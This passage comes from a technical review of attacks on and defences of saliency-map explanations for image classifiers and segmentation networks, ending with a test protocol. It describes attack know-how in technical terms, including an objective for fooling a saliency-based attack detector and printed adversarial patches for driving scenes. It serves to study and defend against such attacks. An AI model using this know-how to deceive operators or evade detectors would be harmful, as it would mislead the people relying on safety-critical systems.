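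Noise can mislead even more when it is used to compare networks before and after a remedy. For example, a network might have a curvature of 1 in each of 10,000 directions and a curvature of 10 in one more. If training removes the 10,000 weak curvatures and leaves the strong one, the typical effect of noise falls to about a tenth, but the worst perturbation does as much damage as before.

### Smoothing the explanation

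The remedies below were all tested on image classifiers. The mathematics behind them also applies to a sum of logits, but their success rates may differ for segmentation models.

The easiest remedy leaves the classifier unchanged. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues used the original ReLU network to predict the label, but computed the map on a copy with the same weights and softplus units in place of the ReLUs, with the softplus parameter $\beta$ set to around 1. On images whose maps they had manipulated, lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, also brought it back as they increased the noise.

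An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with 100 targeted attacks on each version, and the smoothed maps ended up further from the attacker's target than ordinary maps did. The perturbations were about as visible as before or slightly more visible. Softplus needs a single forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input.

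The two methods resemble each other because both replace the abrupt change in a ReLU unit's slope with a gradual one. The slope is either 0 or 1, so its average over noisy inputs is the probability that the noise leaves the input above zero. As the input increases, that probability rises gradually from 0 to 1, just as the slope of softplus does. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two are identical for a single unit and one particular noise distribution. For deeper networks, they show only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

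The smoothed map explains a slightly different function from the one that produced the label. In the two-pixel table, the steadiest map, for $\beta=1$, gives both pixels almost equal importance, although the ReLU network's logit depends only on the first. One can defend the smoothed map as a description of the network's behaviour around the image, but it is less faithful to what the network does at the image.

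A later experiment suggests that smoothing alone achieves little against some attacks. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) averaged maps over noisy copies of the image, drawn uniformly from a ball around it, and then attacked the averaged maps with perturbations of limited L2 length. The table gives the share of the most salient pixels common to the maps before and after the attack. The columns are four ways of training the classifier. TRADES is a form of adversarial training for labels, IG-NORM penalises changes in integrated gradients, and IGR, an earlier method by Wang and Kong, penalises changes in the direction of the map.

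| Map | Ordinary | TRADES | IG-NORM | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.345 | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Vanilla gradient, smoothed | 0.385 | 0.608 | 0.626 | 0.836 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.682 | 0.708 | 0.840 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.530 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.846 |

Smoothing the vanilla gradient of an ordinary classifier raised the overlap by four points, while changing the training raised it by 30 to 49. On the networks trained with TRADES and IG-NORM, smoothing made the overlap slightly worse. TRADES did nearly as well as IG-NORM even though its loss contains no saliency map, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the classifier harder to disturb in general. These results don't contradict the earlier ones outright, because a targeted attack has to produce one particular map, while an attack that only has to displace the top pixels can succeed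 in many ways.

### Training for low curvature

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues applied the remedy during training, combining weight decay and softplus units with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian $H$. Computing that norm exactly takes one backward pass for every input value, which is far too slow. They estimate it instead by drawing a random vector $v$ whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, because the average of $\|Hv\|^2$ over such vectors equals $\|H\|_F^2$. This takes only a few extra backward passes for each training step.

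They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs, and reached an accuracy of up to 88%. Combining all three measures kept the maps most similar when the images were disturbed. The disturbance was Gaussian noise, although the paper describes the noisy images as "adversarially perturbed". A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so noise could understate the worst case by a factor of up to 55. The penalty has the same weakness as the test, because $\|Hv\|^2$ for a random $v$ also measures the effect of noise. Reducing the whole Frobenius norm nearly to zero would also limit the worst-case change, but a moderate reduction might not.

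Low curvature doesn't fully protect the list of most salient pixels either. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* shows that the order of two pixels also depends on the gap between their scores. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the scores and $H_i$ and $H_j$ the corresponding rows of the Hessian, the average gap over perturbations of length up to $\varepsilon$ is at least approximately

$$g_i-g_j-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|H_i-H_j\|_2 .$$

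If the rows differ by 1, this lower limit reaches zero at $\varepsilon=0.02$ for a gap of 0.01 and at $\varepsilon=0.2$ for a gap of 0.1. Pixels with nearly equal scores can swap ranks even in a carefully flattened network. For one photograph in the paper, the perturbed map closer to the original kept only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%. The paper's training method, R2ET, therefore widens the gaps between the top pixels and the rest in addition to penalising the Hessian.

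R2ET also avoids the main computation in adversarial training, which is building a new adversarial image for each training image at each step. The paper estimates that if the attack takes 40 iterations, adversarial training needs about 40 times as much computation as R2ET. The paper also proves that the two approaches are equivalent for a particular set of perturbations, in which each pair of pixels has its own perturbation, but a real attacker must use a single perturbation for all pairs.

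### Adversarial training for steadier maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combine adversarial training with a filter inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blur each feature map with a 3×3 Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps through a 1×1 convolution and add the result to the unblurred maps. The blur is meant to remove abrupt local changes that would otherwise reach the gradient.

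Adversarial training made the maps sparser and kept them more similar under Gaussian noise, and the Gaussian filter improved the similarity further. Bhusal and colleagues also used the relative measure of Agarwal and colleagues, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. On that measure, adversarial training made the vanilla gradient less stable, and the filter restored only part of the lost stability. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and relative instability, for which lower is better.

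| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Relative instability may have risen partly because adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive, so the same change in the map is divided by a smaller number. The type of filter also matters. On ImageNette, a mean filter lowered the instability to 2.52 and a median filter to 2.55, both better than ordinary training. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian filter, the paper gives 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, one above and one below the 4.25 for ordinary training.

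Accuracy fell by about ten points on the two sets of small images and by almost 30 on ImageNette, which contains larger photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under PGD on ImageNette rose from 1.6% to 13.5%, but this is little more than the 10% or so that a model would get by always predicting the same class. Bhusal and colleagues did not attack the maps themselves, so their results show that the maps are more stable under noise, but not that they are robust to adversarial attacks.

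Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision also each rated vanilla gradient maps for 20 images from the three kinds of network, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the filtered network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from plain adversarial training and 15% chose the one from ordinary training.

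The study measures how convincing the maps look. The students trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more, although those networks were about ten points less accurate on the study's two datasets. A tidy map can raise trust whether or not the decision is right, and an attacker could exploit that by choosing a tidy target map.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, put the map into the training loss. They build an adversarial image $x_{adv}$ with PGD and penalise the network for changes in both its output and its Grad-CAM heatmap $\Phi$:

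$$L_{adv}=\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{adv})\big)+\lambda\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_{adv})\|_2 ,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Another term draws the heatmap towards a guide that marks where the network ought to look. To avoid paying people to draw guides, they use a greyscale copy of the photograph. Such a guide is bright wherever the photograph is bright, so for a black ball on a white background it would point to the background.

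On eight sets of photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier trained this way withstood PGD far better than the alternatives. On Caltech101, one of the eight, its accuracy under attack was 98.2%, compared with 77.4% for the next best method and 38.5% for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report an overall gain of 37%, with training taking 16% longer.

The evidence for better explanations is more mixed than the evidence for robust labels. In the paper's ablation, removing the guide left accuracy under attack about the same on most of the eight sets and raised it on some. Adding the guide improved comprehensiveness, the loss of confidence after deleting the salient region, on only four of the eight sets, and sufficiency, which tests whether the salient region alone supports the label, on two. The paper shows the stability of heatmaps under attack for only three images, using PGD perturbations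 optimized to change the label. Training against such perturbations does not expose the network to ones designed to change the heatmap.

Segmentation networks would probably lose accuracy too, since the adversarially trained ones in Halmosi and colleagues' tests already did much worse on clean images, even with no saliency-map term in their training loss.

### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a result, whatever attack produces it. Wang and Kong prove one for the whole map at once. If $h$ is the smoothed map, $M$ the greatest length that an unsmoothed map can have, and $V$ the part of the two noise balls' volume that they don't share, divided by the volume of one ball, then

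$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x+\delta)\big)\ge\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V^2}} .$$

This guarantee needs no assumption about ReLU or curvature, but it can be weak. For a 224×224 colour image, a shift of only 1/288 of the ball's radius halves the overlap, which makes $V=1$. The guaranteed similarity is then 0.71 if $M$ equals $\|h(x)\|$, and 0.10 if $M$ is ten times as large. An operator also can't tell from a single number which parts of the map are safe to rely on.

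Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately by turning the saliency map into something like a segmentation mask, in which the top $K$ per cent of pixels are labelled "important" and the rest "unimportant". They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15 to the image 100 times and compute such a mask for each noisy copy. If the 100 masks are enough to conclude that a pixel would get the same label in more than a share $\tau=0.75$ of all possible noisy copies, the pixel gets that label. Otherwise the method abstains and marks the pixel as uncertain.

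The test allows for chance in the sampling, so at least 89 of a single pixel's 100 votes must match to establish with 99.9% confidence that the true share is above 75%. A guarantee that covers all the pixels together requires more matching votes.

The guarantee works because a small shift of the image hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. If a share $p$ of the copies votes "important", moving the image by a distance $d$ can lower that share to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Important" keeps its majority as long as $d$ is below

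$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10 .$$

The method treats the explanation as a black box, so it works for any kind of map. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. For maps computed at the input layer, vanilla gradients and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. The best were LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation. Each map needs 6,000 masked images and each certificate needs 100 maps, so one photograph requires 600,000 runs of the classifier.

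Gradients at the last spatial layer gave the opposite result. Nearly all of their pixels were certified, but the maps were almost constant grid patterns. Anani and colleagues tested localisation by joining four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and measuring what share of the pixels certified as important lay in the correct photograph. These gradients did no better than the 25% expected by chance. Deleting their top pixels still sharply reduced the classifier's confidence, probably because the grid pattern of deletions disrupted the image. A map can therefore be certified and pass a deletion test without showing where the object is.

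### How small is the certified radius?

An L2 radius of 0.10 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 26 units on the 8-bit scale to one colour value, or 0.07 of a unit to each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image. To obtain this guarantee, the method adds noise with a standard deviation of 38 units.

The attack on the peach maps, which changed the map while holding the mask nearly constant, was larger than this. Its mean squared image change was $1.98\times10^{-6}$. If that is an average over 110,592 colour values that run from 0 to 1, the L2 length of the perturbation is

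$$\sqrt{110{,}592\times1.98\times10^{-6}}\approx0.47,$$

almost five times the certified radius. On the same assumptions, the perturbation of the drone photographs had a length of about 1.5. An L-infinity bound of 8/255, the usual one for dense attacks, allows an L2 length of up to 10.4 on a peach image.

More noise or a higher vote threshold can enlarge the radius. A radius of 0.47 at the same 75% threshold would require a $\sigma$ of 0.69, or 177 units, which would obscure most photographs. With $\sigma$ kept at 0.15, it would require a threshold of 99.9%, and proving that a single pixel meets this threshold would take about 7,600 noisy copies that all agree. Anani and colleagues tested radii up to 0.22, and for most methods the share of certified pixels fell as the radius grew.

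### One certificate for mask and map

For a segmentation network, certifying the map is of limited use if the mask can change. The theorem that Anani and colleagues apply to maps comes from work on certifying masks, which suggests that both could be certified together. One can treat the mask and the binarised map as a single output that gives each pixel two labels, one for its class and one for whether it is "important" or "unimportant". The same noisy copies can then vote on both labels. No certified label of either kind could change within the radius $R$, so an attack that kept the mask and altered the map could succeed only on pixels where the vote had abstained. A 192×192 image would need 73,728 votes to hold at once instead of 36,864, which requires slightly stronger majorities.

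The choice of which region to explain complicates this. If each noisy copy uses its own predicted region, the certificate is valid because the theorem allows any procedure that turns an image into labels, but the votes combine maps that explain different regions. If all the copies use one region taken from the certified mask, the map is easier to interpret, but the region may change if a perturbation makes pixels along its edge start or stop abstaining. A fixed region, such as the whole image or a window chosen in advance, avoids both problems but gives a less specific explanation.

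The network must also be able to segment images with visible noise, which would probably require training it on noisy images. Even then, the method is likely to abstain first at the edges of objects, because the margins between classes are small there and moving an object by a pixel or two changes labels only at its edges. Finally, the certificate covers the mask and map chosen by the vote, so the operator would have to use those instead of the network's ordinary output.

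## Using saliency maps in safety-critical systems

Once a segmentation network is deployed, an operator can check its saliency maps to catch wrong masks, software can search them for signs of an attack, and an auditor can cite them as evidence of what the network relies on. All three uses require the map to contain information that the mask lacks, even when someone is trying to mislead the user.

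### An operator checking the map

If wrong segmentation masks come with unusual saliency maps that operators can recognise in time, the operators can stop a machine or a surgeon from acting on those masks.

This argument has some support, though the evidence here comes from ordinary errors rather than deliberate attacks. Gipiškis describes a peach whose suture line his U-Net segmented poorly. Its gradient map was more scattered than those of well-segmented peaches. He also applied Ablation-CAM, which switches off feature maps inside the network and records the effect on the output. The resulting heatmap covered the oval stone but not the suture line. Hasany and colleagues trained classifiers to judge organ masks from saliency maps, and the classifiers did better than chance.

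An attacker who shifts the mask may also shift the saliency map. Gipiškis suggests a more specific sign of an attack, which might be the cause if the most salient pixels lie outside the object. But maps of correct masks can look like this too, as in Hoyer and colleagues' example of the rider and motorbike. An operator who rejected every mask whose map spread beyond the object would reject many correct ones.

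Networks trained to resist attacks may make the operator's job easier. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) compared five such classifiers with a standard one at detecting fractures in X-rays, after retraining only the last layer of each. Under PGD with a bound of 4/255, the standard classifier's accuracy fell from 93.48% to 0%, while the robust ones kept between 69% and 87%. The robust classifiers' saliency maps also agreed better with the areas a clinician marked as relevant.

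However, the clinician judged the maps and did not use them to catch attacked images. An attacker would also want the operator to see a map that matches the anatomy. Neither this study nor the student ratings collected by Bhusal and colleagues measured how many additional wrong decisions people catch when they have a map.

### Software that looks for unusual maps

Software could inspect every saliency map and raise an alarm when some feature, such as the number of pixels above a threshold, falls outside the range learned from clean images. This would work only if attacked maps differ from clean ones and false alarms are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images are under attack, and the detector flags 80% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones, it would raise eight true alarms and about 500 false ones.

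Several detectors for segmentation networks use signals other than the saliency map. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) report detecting several types of attack from the uncertainty of the network's output. Their method doesn't change the network or require knowledge of how the attacker made the perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) analyses the approach in more depth.

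Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is a common measure of uncertainty. The earlier road pixel has probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, which give an entropy of 0.71. After an attack changes the probabilities to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.11. An attack can therefore make a network more certain, so a detector based on entropy has to look for unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. It would still miss an explanation attack that keeps all the probabilities the same, because the entropy would not change.

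In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) built an attack detector for robots from the image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They froze every layer except the last, trained a new last layer with 102 outputs, and copied the first two rows of that layer's weights into a two-output detector. They don't explain why those two rows should separate clean images from attacked ones.

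Sharawy and colleagues report clearer results for the attack than for the detector. Single-step FGSM lowered the mIoU of a segmentation network from 1.00 to 0.48 at a strength of 0.02, and to 0.10 at a strength of 0.10. The clean score of 1.00 suggests that they compared each mask with the network's own mask for the clean image. In most of the ten training epochs they list, the ResNet-50 detector had a validation accuracy of 0.7 and an average recall of 0.5. If 70% of the images belonged to one class, a two-class detector would get these scores by giving the same answer for every image. ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 1.0 in three epochs and stayed at 0.7 in the other seven, yet they rank ResNet-50 higher. They give no false-alarm rate and did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, so the paper is weak evidence that such detection works.

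Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, did run that test. Their attacks use adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker can print and place in the scene. Such patches tend to cause unusually strong activations inside the network. At each position $(u,v)$ of one layer, the detector takes the largest absolute activation across the feature maps, subtracts the mean for clean images and divides by their standard deviation. With $z_{uv}$ as the result, the score of an image is

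$$s(x)=\sum_{u,v:\;z_{uv}>\theta} z_{uv},$$

where $\theta$ is the 99.9th percentile for clean images. On Cityscapes scenes, a suitable limit on this score separated clean images from patched ones perfectly for the network BiSeNet.

Rossolini and colleagues then optimized patches both to damage the mask and to keep the activations low, with a weight $\beta$ on the damage. They set the detector's threshold using patches with $\beta=0.8$. The detector caught patches with a $\beta$ of 0.8 or more and missed all the others. The patches with the lowest $\beta$ did hardly more damage than random patterns, so the attacker had to do less damage to avoid detection.

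A detector based on saliency maps might not force the same trade-off. To evade it, an attacker with a target mask $t$ would minimise

$$\sum_p L_p\big(x+\delta,t(p)\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G_{A'}(x+\delta,c)-G^{*}\big\|^2,$$

where $L_p$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $p$, $A'$ is the region of class $c$ in the target mask and $G^{*}$ is a map that would look normal for that region. The detector has no clean copy of the image, so $G^{*}$ doesn't have to be the original map. Attacks of this kind have already worked on medical classifiers. The second term costs the attacker computation and perhaps some success, but the defender can only find out how much by running this attack.

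### Maps as evidence in an audit

Suppose a supplier shows an auditor saliency maps indicating that a tumour segmentation network relies on the tumour and not on a label in the corner of the scan. The maps support that conclusion if they are faithful and the supplier could not easily have manipulated them. An outsider who perturbs camera images has little influence over the audit, because the auditor can use other images. The supplier has much more influence, since Heo et al. and Piland et al. showed that fine-tuning can falsify a classifier's maps while preserving its accuracy.

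A supplier can also mislead an auditor without tampering, by choosing the images, saliency method, layer and explained region that give the most reassuring maps. Stability does not prevent this, because even maps certified as stable can be uninformative.

Auditors can reduce these risks by choosing the images themselves and using more than one method to compute the maps from the deployed weights. They can then edit an image to test what its map suggests, as Hoyer and colleagues did with the cow on the road. The result of the edit is stronger evidence than the map. It is also harder to fake, because the supplier would have to change the network's outputs and not only its gradients.

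After an accident, an investigator can recompute a saliency map only if the system has kept the original image file, the version of the network, the class and region being explained, and the settings of the saliency method. A saved heatmap is not enough, because nobody can check how the system produced it.

### Digital access and printed patches

The attacks on saliency maps in the previous sections require control of the digital image. Rossolini and colleagues doubt that such attacks matter much for driving, because someone who controls the car's digital images could attack the whole system more effectively. This is a good argument if the attacker only wants to cause a crash, but a weaker one if the attacker wants to stay unnoticed, because a replaced image or a disabled camera is much easier to discover than a mask that has moved by three pixels.

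An attacker without digital access to the system can still place a printed patch in the scene. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, optimized patches for Cityscapes images, the CARLA driving simulator and a real street. Their loss counts only pixels outside the patch and shifts weight from correctly labelled pixels to wrongly labelled ones as the attack progresses, much as SegPGD does. To prepare the patch for real conditions, they randomly varied its size, position and noise during optimization, a technique called expectation over transformation.

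In the simulator, they could calculate exactly how a billboard would appear from each camera position, and they optimized a patch for each scene. The table gives mIoU for 150×300-pixel patches. The simulator columns are for the first of three scenes, where the patch covered a 3.75 by 7.5 metre billboard.

| Network | Cityscapes, random patch | Cityscapes, adversarial patch | Simulator, random patch | Simulator, adversarial patch |
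|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| BiSeNet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| DDRNet | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Across all three networks and three simulated scenes, mIoU was on average about 0.06 lower with the adversarial patch than with a random one, and at most 0.13 lower. Patches optimized without random changes were stronger on Cityscapes but had almost no effect in the simulator. An attack that works when the patch is pasted into a photograph may therefore have no effect when the patch is on a billboard.

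PSPNet, which is too slow for real-time driving, was much more vulnerable. A 300×600-pixel patch, less than 9% of the image, reduced its mIoU on Cityscapes to 0.01, compared with 0.67 for a random patch. One reason may be that PSPNet pools features over the whole image, which lets a patch affect predictions for distant pixels.

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues printed a patch as a one-by-two-metre poster. It changed a considerable area of ICNet's mask, but parts far from the poster stayed the same, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera. They conclude that their results cast doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks. They also mention that traffic, weather and printing costs limited the outdoor tests, so there is little evidence from real streets.

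In the follow-up, Rossolini and colleagues split the same patch area into two patches. With the largest patches, this lowered ICNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 0.43 to 0.21 and DDRNet's from 0.53 to 0.35, measured outside the patches. They also tried to make pedestrians disappear from the segmentation. Patches optimized for a single image reduced DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians from 0.65 to 0.26. One pair of patches optimized for all images reduced it only from 0.89 to 0.88, though a similar pair that made the model label road as pavement reduced the IoU for road from 0.98 to 0.12.

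They also tried their detector on frames filmed while driving towards the printed poster. It raised an alarm for the closest frames but not for earlier ones, in which the poster changed less than 15% of the labels around it. For this test they accepted false alarms on 1% of clean calibration images. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average.

Neither study computed saliency maps. A patch could be a favourable case for checking them, because a faithful map for the wrong labels should highlight the patch that caused them. An attacker could try to prevent this by including the map in the loss used to optimize the patch. Gipiškis leaves physical attacks on explanations to future work.

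### Fruit, drones, cars and scans

A map's usefulness also depends on who can access the image, how long a person has to look, and how much harm a small error can do. Four settings compare roughly as follows.

| Setting | Who could alter the image | Time to inspect a map | Possible cost of a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit pitting | Someone with access to the plant's cameras or computers | Very little per fruit | Pieces of stone left in the fruit |
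| Drones | Someone with access to the image link, or someone placing a pattern on the ground | None in automatic flight, plenty for later mapping | A landing too close to a person |
| Driving | Someone with access to the car's computer, or someone using a billboard | About 50 milliseconds per frame | A road edge in the wrong place |
| Medical scans | Someone with access to the scanner, the hospital network or the archive | Often minutes | Treatment that misses part of a tumour |

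Medical imaging is the best setting for having a person check saliency maps, because a specialist has time and knows the anatomy. But the likely attacker there has digital access, which the known attacks on saliency maps require. In driving, no person can check the maps, so only software could use them, and it would have to handle a very large number of frames. At a fruit plant, cutting open a sample of the fruit is cheaper than having a person or software check the maps.

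If the mask of a circular tumour 20 pixels wide shifts by two pixels, its Dice score against the original mask is still 0.87. But if each pixel is one millimetre wide, treatment planned from the shifted mask would be two millimetres off.

### What guidance asks for

FUTURE-AI is a set of recommendations for trustworthy AI in medicine. Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021) wrote the original version for medical imaging, with a checklist of 55 points. The current version (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) covers all of healthcare in 30 recommendations, each of which 117 experts from 50 countries approved with less than 5% disagreement.

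Lekadir and colleagues recommend that developers first measure the correctness of explanations by computation and then study how the explanations affect users' confidence and clinical performance. The evaluation should identify limitations, including sensitivity to noise or adversarial attacks and any unreasonable increase in users' confidence. The recommendation doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation size or a pass mark. It is one of only four that they rate as "recommended" rather than "highly recommended" for tools in clinical use.

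Segmentation tools may be exempt even from this. Developers are supposed to agree with users on whether a tool needs explanations, and the guideline's example describes them as "not necessary" for image segmentation but critical for diagnosis. Omitting explanations is reasonable if a clinician checks every outline against the scan, but less so if the mask is used directly in a measurement or a treatment plan, or if the product displays a saliency map anyway.

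Other recommendations deal with attacks but do not mention explanations. The experts disagreed about whether to require systematic tests against adversarial attacks, and many saw this as a matter of cybersecurity. Under the final text, manufacturers and hospitals should protect tools against attacks and regularly evaluate that protection. The recommendation on testing robustness concerns variations in clinical practice, such as different equipment, staff and patients. A developer could therefore follow both recommendations without testing a saliency map against attacks. Under the recommendation on human oversight, people should flag implausible explanations, but this helps only against attacks that make the explanation implausible.

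Lekadir and colleagues write that the EU AI Act classifies all AI tools in healthcare as high risk, and that these tools must meet obligations on safety, transparency and quality and undergo a conformity assessment. Their summary of the Act does not mention testing whether explanations withstand attacks.

### A test protocol

The steps below are for a segmentation system whose users see or rely on saliency maps. The attacks are white-box, so the tester needs the network's weights.

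1. Write down what people or software will use the map for, who could alter the image, and by how much. Fix the network version, the class, the rule for choosing the explained region, the explanation method and the scaling of the map. Set the pass marks now, before seeing any results.

2. Collect at least 300 independent images from the place where the system will run, including small objects and difficult cases. If an attack fails on all 300, its true success rate on similar images is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

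3. On the clean images, run a deletion test to check that the maps are faithful. Then compute reference scores for similarity by comparing each map with the map under random noise of the same size as the planned attacks, and with the map of an unrelated image over the same region.

4. Attack the mask with several dense attacks of at least 300 steps, at bounds of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Add targeted attacks that move one object by 1, 2, 5 and 10 pixels, and record how far it actually moved. Compute each new map over both the old region and the new one.

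5. Attack the map while keeping the mask. Allow only a stated number of labels to change in each object, because a single limit for the whole image could let a small object vanish. Use softplus during the optimization, then save the image in the system's normal file format and test it on the original network. Keep strengthening the attack until the similarity stops falling.

6. Attack both together, aiming for a false mask with a map that looks normal for it. This is the most important test for an operator's check or an automatic detector.

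7. If strangers can place objects in the camera's view, repeat steps 4 to 6 with printed patches at several distances, and use random patches of the same size for comparison.

8. If software will use the maps to detect attacks, set its threshold on separate images. Report the share of attacks it catches, including those from step 6, and the number of false alarms per hour of normal use.

9. If operators will use the maps, give them a mixture of correct, ordinarily wrong and attacked masks, with the time limit they have at work. Show the map to half of them, chosen at random. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of attacked masks caught takes about 80 independent judgements of attacked masks in each group. Count the correct masks they reject as well.

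10. If the attacks in step 6 succeed more often than the pass mark allows, do not count the map as protection against attack, even if step 9 shows that it helps with ordinary errors. Repeat the tests whenever the weights, the camera or the explanation method changes.
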